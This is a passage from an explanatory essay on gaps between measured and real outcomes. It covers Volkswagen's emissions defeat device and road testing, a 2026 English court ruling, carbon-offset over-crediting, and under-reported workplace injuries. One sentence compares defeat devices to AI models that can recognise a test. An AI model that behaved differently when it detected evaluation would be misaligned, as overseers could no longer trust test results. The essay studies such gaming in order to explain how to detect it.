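| Another make, car C | Urea solution | Not included | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

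The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, and car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. This comparison may understate the difference, because the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher, whereas the road tests began with a warm engine.

Car C showed that a diesel could meet the American limit in much ordinary driving. Without that result, Volkswagen could have argued more plausibly that the laboratory limit was unrealistic for the road. Thompson and colleagues said that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. Their measurements showed that emissions were much higher on the road, but not whether the cause was deliberate software, poor engineering or a fault that their checks had missed.

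Volkswagen used this uncertainty to delay the regulators for well over a year. Employees learned of the results in about March 2014, and by the end of April a presentation to a supervisor had covered the fines the company might face if regulators found the device. Instead of disclosing it, the engineers' task force offered repairs and false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. The California regulator ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions.

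Road tests gave regulators good questions to ask Volkswagen, but they got a true answer by threatening not to certify the 2016 models, which would have kept those cars off the market. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would keep the device secret at a meeting with the California regulator. An employee ignored the script and told the regulator that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

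According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion, in addition to earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the environmental harm. The total is about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. Sentencing guidelines suggested a criminal fine of at least $17 billion, but prosecutors took about 20% off for cooperation and credited Volkswagen with $11 billion that it had already agreed to pay in settlements. Worldwide, Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in 11 million vehicles and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

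Penalties like these deter cheating only if manufacturers think they are likely enough to be caught. If a manufacturer gained $1,000 per car by cheating, the expected cost of a $34,000 penalty per car would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection was above about 3%. But if regulators rely on a laboratory test that the software always recognises, the chance might be lower than that. In 2006 Volkswagen's managers also had little reason to expect a penalty on this scale, since General Motors had paid only $11 million.

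### Gaps without a Volkswagen-style device

Emissions can be much higher on the road than in the official test even if a car has no software that detects the test. Car C emitted about 10 times the limit on the mountain road, but Thompson and colleagues did not suggest that it had a defeat device. A control system that works well in the test may work poorly on hills, and a manufacturer has little reason to improve it if only the test counts.

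Some features fall between this kind of gap and Volkswagen's method, because they rely on something typical of tests without identifying any particular one. Contag and colleagues found an example in the Fiat 500X, a diesel car sold in Europe. Its software cleared the storage catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of an official test. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer is arguably consistent with that, since it runs the same way in the laboratory and on the road. The effect was still similar to that of detecting a test, because on any trip longer than the test, the car would pollute less at the start than at the end.

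Road measurements of other diesels were accumulating before the scandal broke. The ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data to cover 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. All but one of the suppliers of the European data took part in a European Commission working group planning to add a road test to the approval process. European officials were therefore working on a new test at least a year before Volkswagen's admission, because they already doubted that laboratory tests gave them enough information.

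West Virginia University (2017) reported another round of tests in which average emissions on the road were 3 to 20 times the US government's laboratory limit. Daniel Carder, who led the university's centre, pointed out that the country had no standard for testing passenger cars in use, so the comparison was not a formal test of compliance. His team had also reproduced the road route on rollers. If a car emits much more on the road than on rollers at the same speeds, the speed pattern alone cannot explain the difference.

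### The English ruling of 2026

The High Court in London considered which gaps are illegal in a case with about 1.6 million claimants, who alleged that diesel cars from several manufacturers contained prohibited defeat devices. The first trial examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan between 2012 and 2017. Lady Justice Cockerill rejected most of the allegations on 10 July 2026.

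According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's official summary of its judgment, both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test. They disagreed about how much more a manufacturer could deliberately allow a car to emit outside the test than during it.

The claimants argued that a feature could be a defeat device if it made the emissions controls less effective in normal driving. In the judge's view, this was not enough, because a defeat device also has to sense something about the test, including its boundary, and has to have the purpose of making the controls work better in the test than outside it.

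Volkswagen's curves would clearly meet this definition. A feature that weakened the controls in cold weather might not, even if the official test always took place in a warm laboratory, unless the claimants could show that it was meant to improve test results. The Fiat timer is harder to classify. Its limit is close to the length of a test, which might count as sensing the test's boundary, but a court would still have to decide the timer's purpose.

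The judge did find some prohibited devices, including a coolant temperature setting in Mercedes cars, which an update removed in December 2015, and a fuel injection strategy in some older Peugeot-Citroën cars. According to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing many of the claimants, these devices affected three of the 20 sample vehicles, and the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device made any practical difference to emissions in the car tested.

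Leigh Day objected that the judge had declined to follow several decisions of the European Union's highest court, so that devices that would probably be illegal in the EU are now legal in Britain. According to the court's summary, more devices would have been unlawful under a broader definition, including some in cars from each of the five manufacturers. Leigh Day said that a majority of the sample cars would have had unlawful devices. Most of the individual allegations would still have failed. Some of the features operated only outside normal driving conditions, and in other cases the claimants had not proved that emissions controls became less effective.

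This was also difficult to prove for technical reasons. The judge held that analysing a car's software and design on paper would usually not be enough without test data, but that the test data were hard to interpret and no method of isolating the effect of one setting was entirely satisfactory. An outsider may therefore measure a large gap on the road without being able to tell how much of it any particular feature causes.

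The litigation continues. The judge held that car owners have a right to sue over breaches of the regulations, which Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) called a significant consolation for the claimants. The firm also reported that Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings that went against them. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October. They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) said they intended to do so. The court had scheduled a further trial for October on damages and other remedies. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes the owners nothing because they suffered no loss, according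 to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

The broader American definition has an advantage for someone designing a metric, because it depends on what a feature does in ordinary driving and requires the manufacturer to justify any exception. Under the English definition, an outsider has to establish the feature's purpose, and the company usually holds the best evidence of that. The narrower English definition does give engineers more certainty, which is useful because every engine has to adjust to conditions and some of those adjustments will raise emissions. A regulator could provide similar certainty by setting a separate limit for emissions on the road, so that the result would matter more than the feature's purpose.

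### Road tests, varied tests and software inspection

The EU introduced road tests for new car models in 2017. In the United States, Volkswagen's settlement required the company to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. The strongest argument for road tests is that they detected this cheating after the laboratory test had missed it for years. They also reveal gaps between laboratory and road emissions whether the cause is a defeat device, a timer or a control system that works poorly on hills.

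The main disadvantage of road tests is that their results vary much more than those of laboratory tests. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, six times the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.21 grams. On flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, its emissions were below the limit. A tester who chose only those stretches would have found nothing wrong, while one who chose only mountain roads might have failed car C as well. Variation of this size hardly matters when a car emits 20 times the limit, but it makes cars near the limit difficult to judge.

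Regulators can specify which routes, temperatures and driving styles count in a road test, and allow a margin above the laboratory limit. Each specification makes the results easier to compare but gives manufacturers a new boundary to design for. For instance, if a road test counted only trips above a certain temperature, a manufacturer could pass it with controls that worked poorly in the cold. Road testing is therefore most useful when the permitted conditions cover most of the driving people do.

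Regulators could also keep testing in the laboratory but vary the speed pattern. This could have exposed Volkswagen's early software, which would have switched the car to its road settings during any pattern that strayed outside all of the software's curves. A laboratory could have run the official test, then an unfamiliar pattern, and looked for a sudden rise in emissions.

Varying only the speed would not have caught every device. A 20-minute test would have missed the Fiat timer at any speed. The steering check would also have been hard to get around, because it relied on a feature of the rollers themselves and its looser curves matched many driving patterns. A thorough tester would have to vary the length of the test, the temperature and the use of equipment such as air conditioning, and sometimes turn the steering wheel or take the car outside. The more signs of a test a device can detect,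 the more the test has to resemble ordinary driving. The same problem arises with AI models that can recognise a test.

Fixed tests are still worth keeping because they let an independent laboratory check a manufacturer's figures under the same conditions. A regulator could publish one test and keep others secret to check whether emissions are as low under other conditions. Lazear's argument about police patrols supports this combination when penalties are high. If a manufacturer risks a penalty of $34,000 per car, even a modest chance of an unannounced test should make it worthwhile to keep the emissions controls working in all driving conditions.

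Inspecting the software is much quicker than either kind of test. Contag and colleagues' tool took an average of less than two minutes per software version, which they estimated was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. Inspection can also find evidence of intent that exhaust measurements cannot, such as code that compares a trip with the distance curves of ten official tests, for which there is no obvious innocent reason.

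However, the tool looks only for curves of the kind Volkswagen used and does not cover devices like the Fiat timer, which the researchers found by hand. A manufacturer that knew about the tool could recognise tests in some other way, such as by air pressure or engine torque. The researchers also depended on documents leaked to enthusiasts, and could not be completely certain that these were authentic. A regulator could demand the code and its documentation directly, but would need inspectors skilled enough to understand them and independent enough of the manufacturer to report what they found.

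Software inspection and road testing compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, because the code can reveal what a feature is designed to do and a road test measures how much the car pollutes. In the Volkswagen case, regulators had road measurements by 2014 but not the code, and the company was able to offer false explanations for more than a year. An inspector who found the curves but had no road data might have been unable to prove that the emissions controls had become less effective, since the English judge thought analysis on paper was usually insufficient for that.

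## Choosing a baseline: carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a project that someone pays for to compensate for their greenhouse gas emissions. For example, an airline might help protect a rainforest and tell its passengers that the carbon in the surviving trees makes up for the exhaust from their flight. The airline buys credits that the project earns. Each credit should represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect, that the project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Some buyers use credits for voluntary claims such as "carbon neutral", and others use them to meet legal limits on emissions.

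For carbon offsets, measured safety is the number of credits issued, and real safety is the tonnes of emissions the project avoided or removed. Over-crediting means issuing more credits than there were tonnes avoided or removed. It can do direct harm, because buyers may keep emitting, believing the credits cancel their emissions.

A regulator who doubts a car's laboratory emissions results can measure its exhaust on the road. Carbon credits are harder to check because they depend partly on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

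### Calculating a credit

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, express a project's effect as

baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage).

The baseline is an estimate of the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Nobody can observe those emissions once the project begins, so developers have to estimate them from past trends or from similar places. Satellites or meters can often measure the project's actual emissions fairly well.

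A reduction has additionality if it would not have happened without the money from selling credits. If a landowner never intended to cut down any trees, paying for their protection changes nothing, and the correct number of credits is zero.

Leakage is harm that moves elsewhere. A timber company barred from logging a protected forest may log the one next to it. Even if it does not, demand for timber remains, so another company may cut more.

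Suppose a project protects a forest of 100,000 hectares. These numbers are invented:

| | Share of forest lost in a year | Hectares lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's prediction without the project | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| Observed in the project | 0.5% | 500 |
| Observed in similar forests outside | 0.64% | 640 |

The developer claims to have saved 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 hectares. Judging by the similar forests, the project saved only 640 − 500 = 140, so the claim is 10.7 times too large. The project still reduced deforestation by more than a fifth. The developer reported the 500 hectares accurately, so all of the error is in the baseline.

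The estimate of 140 hectares is also uncertain, because it depends on a small difference between two rates. If the outside forests had lost 0.74%, the project would have saved 240 hectares and the ratio would be 6.3. If they had lost 0.54%, it would have saved 40 hectares and the ratio would be 37.5. So researchers can agree that a project received far too many credits and still disagree widely about the ratio. If 70% of the avoided clearing moved elsewhere, which is called leakage, the 140 hectares would shrink to 42.

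### The gap across project types

Probst and colleagues searched for studies that measured the effects of carbon projects through experiments or careful comparisons. They found 14 studies of 2,346 projects that earned credits, and 51 studies of similar activities, such as handing out efficient stoves, that earned no credits. They used the 14 studies to calculate how many credits represented real emission reductions, and the other 51 to help interpret the results.

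They estimated that less than 16% of the credits were real. The projects they covered had received 972 million credits, of which about 812 million probably represented no reduction at all. (Those totals give a figure slightly above 16%.) The results varied greatly by project type:

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% | Some factories produced more of the gas |
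| Protecting forests from clearing | 25% | Baselines predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying SF₆, another waste gas | 16% | Factories produced more of the gas |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated use of the stoves and fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Projects seemed viable without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant reduction | Forests already held more carbon than the baseline |

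Wind power shows why additionality is hard to judge. A wind farm generates clean electricity, but it earns most of its money by selling that electricity, so credits seldom determine whether it gets built. In India, companies built some wind farms in less windy places and farther from substations without selling any credits. Developers would therefore probably have built many of the better-placed farms that sold credits even without them.

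The problem with cookstoves is closer to that with diesel cars, because some developers relied on laboratory efficiency ratings. In one Indian project, researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant effect on how much wood they burned. Of the households with a new stove, 40% also kept using the old one. Probst and colleagues report that the risk of over-crediting was lowest for a method that directly meters stove or fuel use, while the other methods relied at least partly on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants.

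The synthesis covers about a fifth of the credits ever issued, so its 16% figure is not an estimate for all carbon credits. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of several large sectors, including waste management. The evidence is also narrower than the number of projects suggests, because 1,966 of the 2,346 were wind farms in China and India, and the results for waste gases come from only a few factories. Counting effects that were not statistically significant as zero could hide small real benefits. However, the calculation leaves out double counting and the risk that a protected forest later burns down, and few of the studies measured leakage, so Probst and colleagues consider 812 million a lower bound.

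### Why forest projects claimed too much

The most detailed evidence on baselines comes from REDD+ ("Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation") projects, which protect tropical forests. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations of 44 of these projects, 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020. All 44 used methods approved by Verra, the largest certifier of voluntary credits.

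The developers had predicted deforestation from its past rate in a "reference area" that they chose. The evaluators instead compared each project with similar unprotected land after the fact. In one evaluation, researchers paired each of thousands of small plots inside each project with a plot outside it that was in the same country and ecological region and had the same type of forest cover. The paired plots were also similar in elevation, slope, travel time to the nearest healthcare and the recent history of the surrounding forest. The researchers then used satellite images to measure how much forest each group lost.

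The evaluations suggest that 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12 of the 42 for which the researchers could calculate a margin of error. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was 4.1, excluding the eight projects that seemed to have had no benefit. A few very large projects produced most of the excess, and without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the overall ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed.

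Some people in the industry argued that the global satellite maps used by researchers missed deforestation that the developers' own maps detected, which would make the baselines look too high. Swinfield and colleagues tested this inside 36 projects and found that the global map showed more deforestation, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps. With a narrower definition of deforestation, the two figures were about the same.

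The reference areas were a more likely cause. For 17 projects, the researchers could trace these areas from published maps, and found them generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. At one project in Peru, travel to healthcare took an average of 25.5 hours from inside the project but 13.8 hours from the adjacent reference area. A forest that is easier to reach is usually easier to clear. The median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the matched land, although the difference was not statistically significant.

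For these 17 projects, the median claim was that 0.95% of the forest was saved each year, while the matched comparison supported 0.18%. Swinfield and colleagues then replaced one part of the calculation at a time to see how much of this gap it explained. Using the developers' measurements inside the projects accounted for 2% of the gap, and using their reference areas accounted for another 57%. Allowing for the lower deforestation shown by the developers' maps reduced the total by 37 percentage points. They attributed the remaining 78% to the models that predicted future deforestation. They acknowledge that this division is very uncertain. The sample was small, and the share assigned to the models is what the other factors did not explain.

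The models left plenty of room for favourable accounting. Verra had approved four methods for these projects, and each allowed further choices about the area and the type of forecast. Most developers used a method or settings that substantially overestimated the benefit, even though more credible options were often available. The developer and the certifier both earned more when a project received more credits, and neither had to falsify a measurement to increase the number of credits.

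Evaluators also disagree. *Just 6 percent of carbon offsets for curbing deforestation lead to emissions reductions* (Gopal, 2023) reports that an earlier, much harsher study by West and colleagues found evidence of reduced deforestation at only eight of 26 projects. For the 18 projects with enough public information, the study estimated that 5.4 million of up to 89 million expected credits were real. Probst and colleagues compared estimates by West's team and another team for 26 projects that both had studied. One team estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and their results for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4. These studies are therefore better evidence of widespread over-crediting than of how many credits any one project deserved.

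Verra rejected the conclusion that these projects consistently received too many credits. It objected to the use of "synthetic controls", which are weighted mixes of similar areas without a project. It also criticized West's team for using deforestation data that had changed in 2011, when the University of Maryland improved its methods. Gopal reports that the team removed the control areas that the change might have affected and reached the same conclusion. Verra maintained its objections.

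A matched comparison could still be wrong if the projects differed from the control areas in a way the researchers did not measure, such as land value. Swinfield and colleagues used travel time to healthcare as a proxy for this, but it is a rough one because a town with a clinic may not have a sawmill. They cite an analysis showing that an unmeasured factor would need several times the effect of the strongest measured one to undermine the evidence of over-crediting. In May, Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by "unobserved" variables* (2026) reported a similar finding in response to industry claims. The exact baseline will always be debatable, but the kinds of measurement error critics have proposed are unlikely to account for most of a tenfold gap.

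### California's regional averages

A government can prevent developers from inventing their own baselines by requiring an official average. California did something like this in its forest programme, but landowners could still earn credits without changing anything. *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), an analysis by the nonprofit CarbonPlan, traces how this happened.

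In most of the programme's forest projects, developers promise to store more carbon by managing existing forests differently, for instance by letting trees grow longer between harvests. Each developer describes a typical harvesting plan and estimates the average carbon the forest would hold under that plan over 100 years, which becomes the baseline. If the forest holds more carbon than the baseline at the start, the project receives credits for the difference straight away. To prevent unrealistically low baselines, the rules don't allow a baseline below the regional average for supposedly similar forests.

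About 90% of projects reported a baseline at or within 5% of this minimum. The minimum had in effect become the baseline, so any error in the regional average led almost directly to an error in the number of credits.

The errors were large because the averages combined very different forests. In the Southern Cascades region of northern California, land dominated by tanoak held an average of 192.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, while land with ponderosa pine held 60.4. The wet western part held 31.5 tonnes per acre more than the regional average, and almost all of the region's projects were there. An owner of 10,000 acres of typical forest there would start 315,000 tonnes above the regional average. At the $13.67 per credit that Badgley and colleagues used, this would be worth about $4.3 million before any deductions.

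The researchers recalculated the average for each project using only forests with similar tree species, then reapplied California's rules. Across 65 projects with 102 million credits, they found net over-crediting of 30 million credits, or 29.4% (90% confidence interval: 20.1% to 37.8%). The excess was worth about $410 million. One project, mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, had received about twice as many credits as it should have.

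This method avoids the main weakness of the tropical forest studies, their reliance on an estimate of what landowners would otherwise have done. It corrects one number in the rules and assumes that everything else is right, so the result is not a full estimate of the programme's real effect. Probst and colleagues drew on two other studies, covering 106 projects under the same rules, that examined whether owners had changed how they managed their forests. Neither found a significant overall change, and one found that owners had harvested this land relatively lightly for decades before the projects began.

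Badgley and colleagues think some developers probably exploited the rules on purpose, but their calculation does not depend on whether they did. An owner in the wet west could have benefited without knowing how the state had calculated the average.

A regional average would give roughly the right total if forests joined at random, because the excess credits for carbon-rich forests would balance the missing credits for carbon-poor ones. But joining was voluntary, and owners whose forests were below the average had little reason to apply, so the errors did not cancel out. A more precise average helps, but even a very precise one leaves some variation that volunteers can exploit.

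### Factories that produced more waste gas

Owners of chemical factories could also raise the baseline directly by producing more of the gas they earned credits for destroying. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and factories that make sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) for electrical equipment lose some of it as waste. Both gases warm the atmosphere thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of either earned thousands of credits.

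These projects usually had strong additionality, because factories had no commercial reason to destroy the gas unless a law required it. Destroying gas equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than €1, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. A factory could make a profit by producing more waste and then destroying it, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

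Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian factories produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it under Joint Implementation, a carbon-credit scheme created by the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. At one factory in Perm, waste SF₆, a greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful output before crediting to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. If 2% was the right baseline, about 88% of the credits for destroying the gas brought no climate benefit.

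Waste increased without a matching increase in useful products, so ordinary business growth is an unlikely explanation. Schneider estimated that the Russian factories received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. The factory owners did not respond to questions from *Nature*. Host countries could approve projects without review by the scheme's international committee, and only 3% of the scheme's credits came from projects the committee had reviewed.

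Schneider had already found signs of the same behaviour in the Clean Development Mechanism, a larger Kyoto scheme for projects in developing countries. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), he showed that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. This is convincing evidence of gaming because it compares the same factories with and without the reward.

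The total effect in that larger scheme is less certain. A study reported by Carbon Pulse found that factories that had increased production while the scheme was setting its baselines received substantially too many credits, while others received significantly too few. The two errors may have cancelled out, but the scheme still rewarded factories for producing more waste.

The scheme's board later revised its rules for HFC-23, but most factories stopped requesting credits before they had to use the new rules, because demand had collapsed. Probst and colleagues say that a revised method for nitrous oxide from nitric acid factories probably awards fewer credits than the reductions that projects achieve. A cautious baseline is therefore possible, at least for an industrial process that engineers understand well and whose emissions have few other causes of change.

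### Can better rules fix offsets?

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) argue in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* that most types of offset project cannot be fixed. They reviewed about 25 years of research and found that the same problems persisted through repeated reforms. The Clean Development Mechanism had unusually strict oversight, yet a 2016 European Commission study found that 85% of the projects it examined were unlikely to deliver emissions reductions that were both additional and accurately counted. California designed its programme to avoid that scheme's problems but still issued too many credits.

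Their main argument is that no inspector can get the information needed to tell whether a company would have made an investment anyway. The company knows this much better than a regulator, and the companies that would have invested anyway have the most to gain from applying. They cite a study of Chinese manufacturers in the Clean Development Mechanism, which concluded that projects that would have happened without credits could still get through even when technical monitoring was almost perfect. Other incentives add to the problem, since developers hire the firms that verify their claims and many buyers prefer cheap credits. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20 companies that used the most credits from three large registries got 87% of them from project types with a high risk of over-crediting.

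Romm and colleagues would stop using forest protection, forest management, renewable energy and soil carbon as offsets. They consider a few types fixable, including rigorously measured clean cookstove projects and landfill gas capture. Companies could still pay for forest conservation as a contribution to climate efforts, but could not count it against their own emissions.

Swinfield and colleagues also think the original forest methods failed, but they propose repairing the baseline. Two newer methods, Verra's VM0048 and the ART TREES standard, already make some of the repairs. They base the forecast on the average rate of deforestation across a country or region over the previous five or six years. Developers no longer choose the reference area, and data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis. This removes one of the main sources of bias in the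 earlier projects.

However, the new methods still assume that past deforestation predicts future deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues cite research which found that, in regions without such programmes, actual deforestation differed from these predictions by up to 100%. If governments join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, they will receive credits for a decline they did not cause. VM0048 also allows individual projects to use a map that predicts where in the region deforestation will occur, which brings back some of the modelling that went wrong before.

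Four of the 26 experts on a panel of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry body that reviews crediting methods, opposed approving the new method. Verra replied that no forecast can be perfect, that it updates baselines every four to six years, and that developers are unlikely to know more about deforestation risk than Verra's own regional assessments show. It also argued that excess credits in one area would cancel out missing credits in another. Separately, Verra said that falling deforestation largely results from government action and forest projects, so a baseline that includes the fall becomes more conservative over time.

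Regular updates should limit how long an error lasts. The argument that errors cancel out is weaker, because it holds only if under-credited areas join as readily as over-credited ones, and in California they did not. The new method's risk maps may separate areas better than California's averages did, but only if they predict well. Verra may be right that some of the decline comes from conservation efforts, but a project should receive credits only for its own contribution, and a regional trend doesn't show how much that is.

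Swinfield and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the baseline after the period ends, when evaluators can see what happened on matched land. This need not delay payment, since developers must already measure deforestation inside the project before they receive credits. Newer methods for planting trees and managing existing forests have begun to work this way. Forest protection projects have not, partly because developers would not be able to predict their income and partly because existing projects would lose so many credits.

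In the worked example, this change would reduce the credited area from 1,500 hectares to 140, so the price of each credit would have to rise almost elevenfold for the project to earn the same income. The developer would also face a new risk, because the project would earn nothing in a year when a drop in timber prices cut deforestation outside it from 0.64% to 0.5%, however well it had protected its own forest. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers deal with the uncertainty by buying from several projects, or that certifiers issue fewer credits than the central estimate supports.

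Calculating the baseline afterwards would correct poor predictions but would not solve leakage. Romm and colleagues cite research that typically estimated leakage through the timber market at above 70%. Yet among 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no leakage, 28 deducted a median of 6% for it, and the rest provided no data. Verra says that its new method includes monitoring surrounding areas for displaced deforestation, and that individual projects cannot practically account for leakage to other countries. This may be true, but cutting trees affects the atmosphere wherever it happens. The case for repair is therefore stronger for cookstoves, which reduce the demand for wood, than for projects that only restrict the supply.

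Correcting a baseline after the credits have been sold is also difficult. The Kariba project in Zimbabwe received about 10 million excess credits, and reddmonitor estimates in *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw"* that replacing them would cost US$37 million. The developer said in September 2025 that it had not issued the credits and that Verra had. Verra has a reserve of 72 million credits, but may not have planned for it to cover both excess credits and natural losses such as wildfires. Checking the baseline before issuing credits would avoid much of this dispute.

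Buyers have already responded to the evidence. Romm and colleagues report that sales in the voluntary market fell from $2.1 billion in 2021 to $723 million in 2023, and Wood Central's *REDD+ Credits Oversold 11-Fold, but Four in Five Cut Deforestation* (2026) put the market at around $500 million in April. The decline could encourage certifiers to improve their methods, but it reduces the money available to projects that do protect forests.

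Governments are building a new UN market under the 2015 Paris climate agreement to replace the Clean Development Mechanism. The new market's rules require additionality and an allowance for leakage, but Romm and colleagues point out that most existing certifiers already claim to meet those requirements. *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* (Jain, 2026) reported in July that a backlog and the slow introduction of new methods were limiting the supply of credits. The market's first credits came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. The Global Forest Coalition (2026) reports in *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* that by October more than 130 groups were asking the UN to suspend those credits and investigate the project independently.

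## Counting reported events: workplace injury rates

A workplace injury enters the statistics only if the worker reports it and the employer records it, and both may have something to lose by doing so. This can make injuries hard to count even though they have already happened. The right number of credits for a forest project is harder to determine because it depends on trees that someone might have cut down.

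### The formula and its uses

The lost-time injury rate is

(injuries that keep a worker off work × 200,000) / hours worked.

The lost-time injury rate is the number of injuries that make someone miss work per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers who lose time to an injury each year. For example, a factory with 500 full-time employees works about a million hours a year. If five injuries make someone miss work that year, its rate is 1.0. The total recordable incident rate uses the same formula but also counts injuries that need medical treatment beyond first aid or lead to restricted duties or a transfer to another job.

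Both rates depend on the hours worked as well as the injuries. If the factory's owner includes an office whose staff also work a million hours and have no injuries, the combined rate is 0.5, although the factory is as dangerous as before.

In the United States, many insurers use injury rates when they set premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injured workers' treatment and lost wages. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. Companies also ask contractors for their rates before hiring them.

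Some employers pass this pressure on to their workers. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers, and 45% of those with at least 250 workers, rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates had such a scheme, compared with 13% of the others. The clients' requests may have prompted some of these schemes, but large manufacturers, which more often had schemes, might also receive more requests.

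### From accident to statistic

Suppose a worker at the factory cuts a hand badly on a machine and needs time off. The factory's rate should rise from 1.0 to 1.2, but the injury can be left out of the count at several points. Many of the examples below come from the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Hidden Tragedy* (2008), which the committee's Democratic majority staff compiled from interviews, testimony, research and news stories. These examples show how injuries go uncounted, but not how often this happens.

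Workers may not report their injuries. Steelworkers described "bloody pocket syndrome", in which someone hides a cut hand until the end of the shift for fear of punishment. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* that workers also stayed silent because reporting took too much effort, they did not know how to report, or they thought of injuries as part of the job.

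If the worker does report the cut, the treatment can determine whether it counts. The employer must record an injury that needs stitches, which are medical treatment, but not one that needs only a bandage, which is first aid. A professional association representing 5,000 doctors told OSHA that doctors routinely faced pressure to undertreat injuries. A welder on the San Francisco Bay Bridge said that a safety manager always came into the examination room with him, and that these managers tried to negotiate the wording of the doctor's report.

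The employer can also bring the worker back immediately on light duties. A slaughterhouse employee told Congress that a colleague whose broken leg was in a full cast had to return the day after the accident or lose his job, which let the company avoid recording a lost day. The injury should still have counted towards the recordable rate, because a cast is more than first aid. On the Bay Bridge, co-workers carried a man with a serious knee injury onto tugboats for months so that the records would show no lost time or restricted work.

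Finally, the injured person may work for someone else. Under American rules, a contractor that supervises its own workers records their injuries in its own log. A factory that hires a contractor for its most dangerous job can therefore lower its rate even if just as many people get hurt there. The official national survey leaves out injuries to self-employed people.

Hiding a lost workday is misreporting, while choosing a bandage to keep an injury below the recording threshold, or contracting out a dangerous job to improve the rate, is favourable accounting. Some injuries go unrecorded without any gaming, because the person who keeps the log usually does it as a minor task and may never have learned the rules.

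### How many injuries go unreported

Asking workers directly can reveal unreported injuries. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed workers at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said that one had cost them time off or restricted their work. The workers judged for themselves whether work had caused their problems, which is often hard to tell with conditions such as back pain. Even so, a sixfold gap is too large to be explained by occasional paperwork errors.

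Kyung and colleagues reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 91% figure is the share of nursing-home workers with low back pain who had not filed a compensation claim. In a survey of surgeons in training, 51% had not reported needlestick injuries to management. Someone who files no claim may still have told a supervisor, so these percentages do not directly measure how much the injury rate undercounts injuries.

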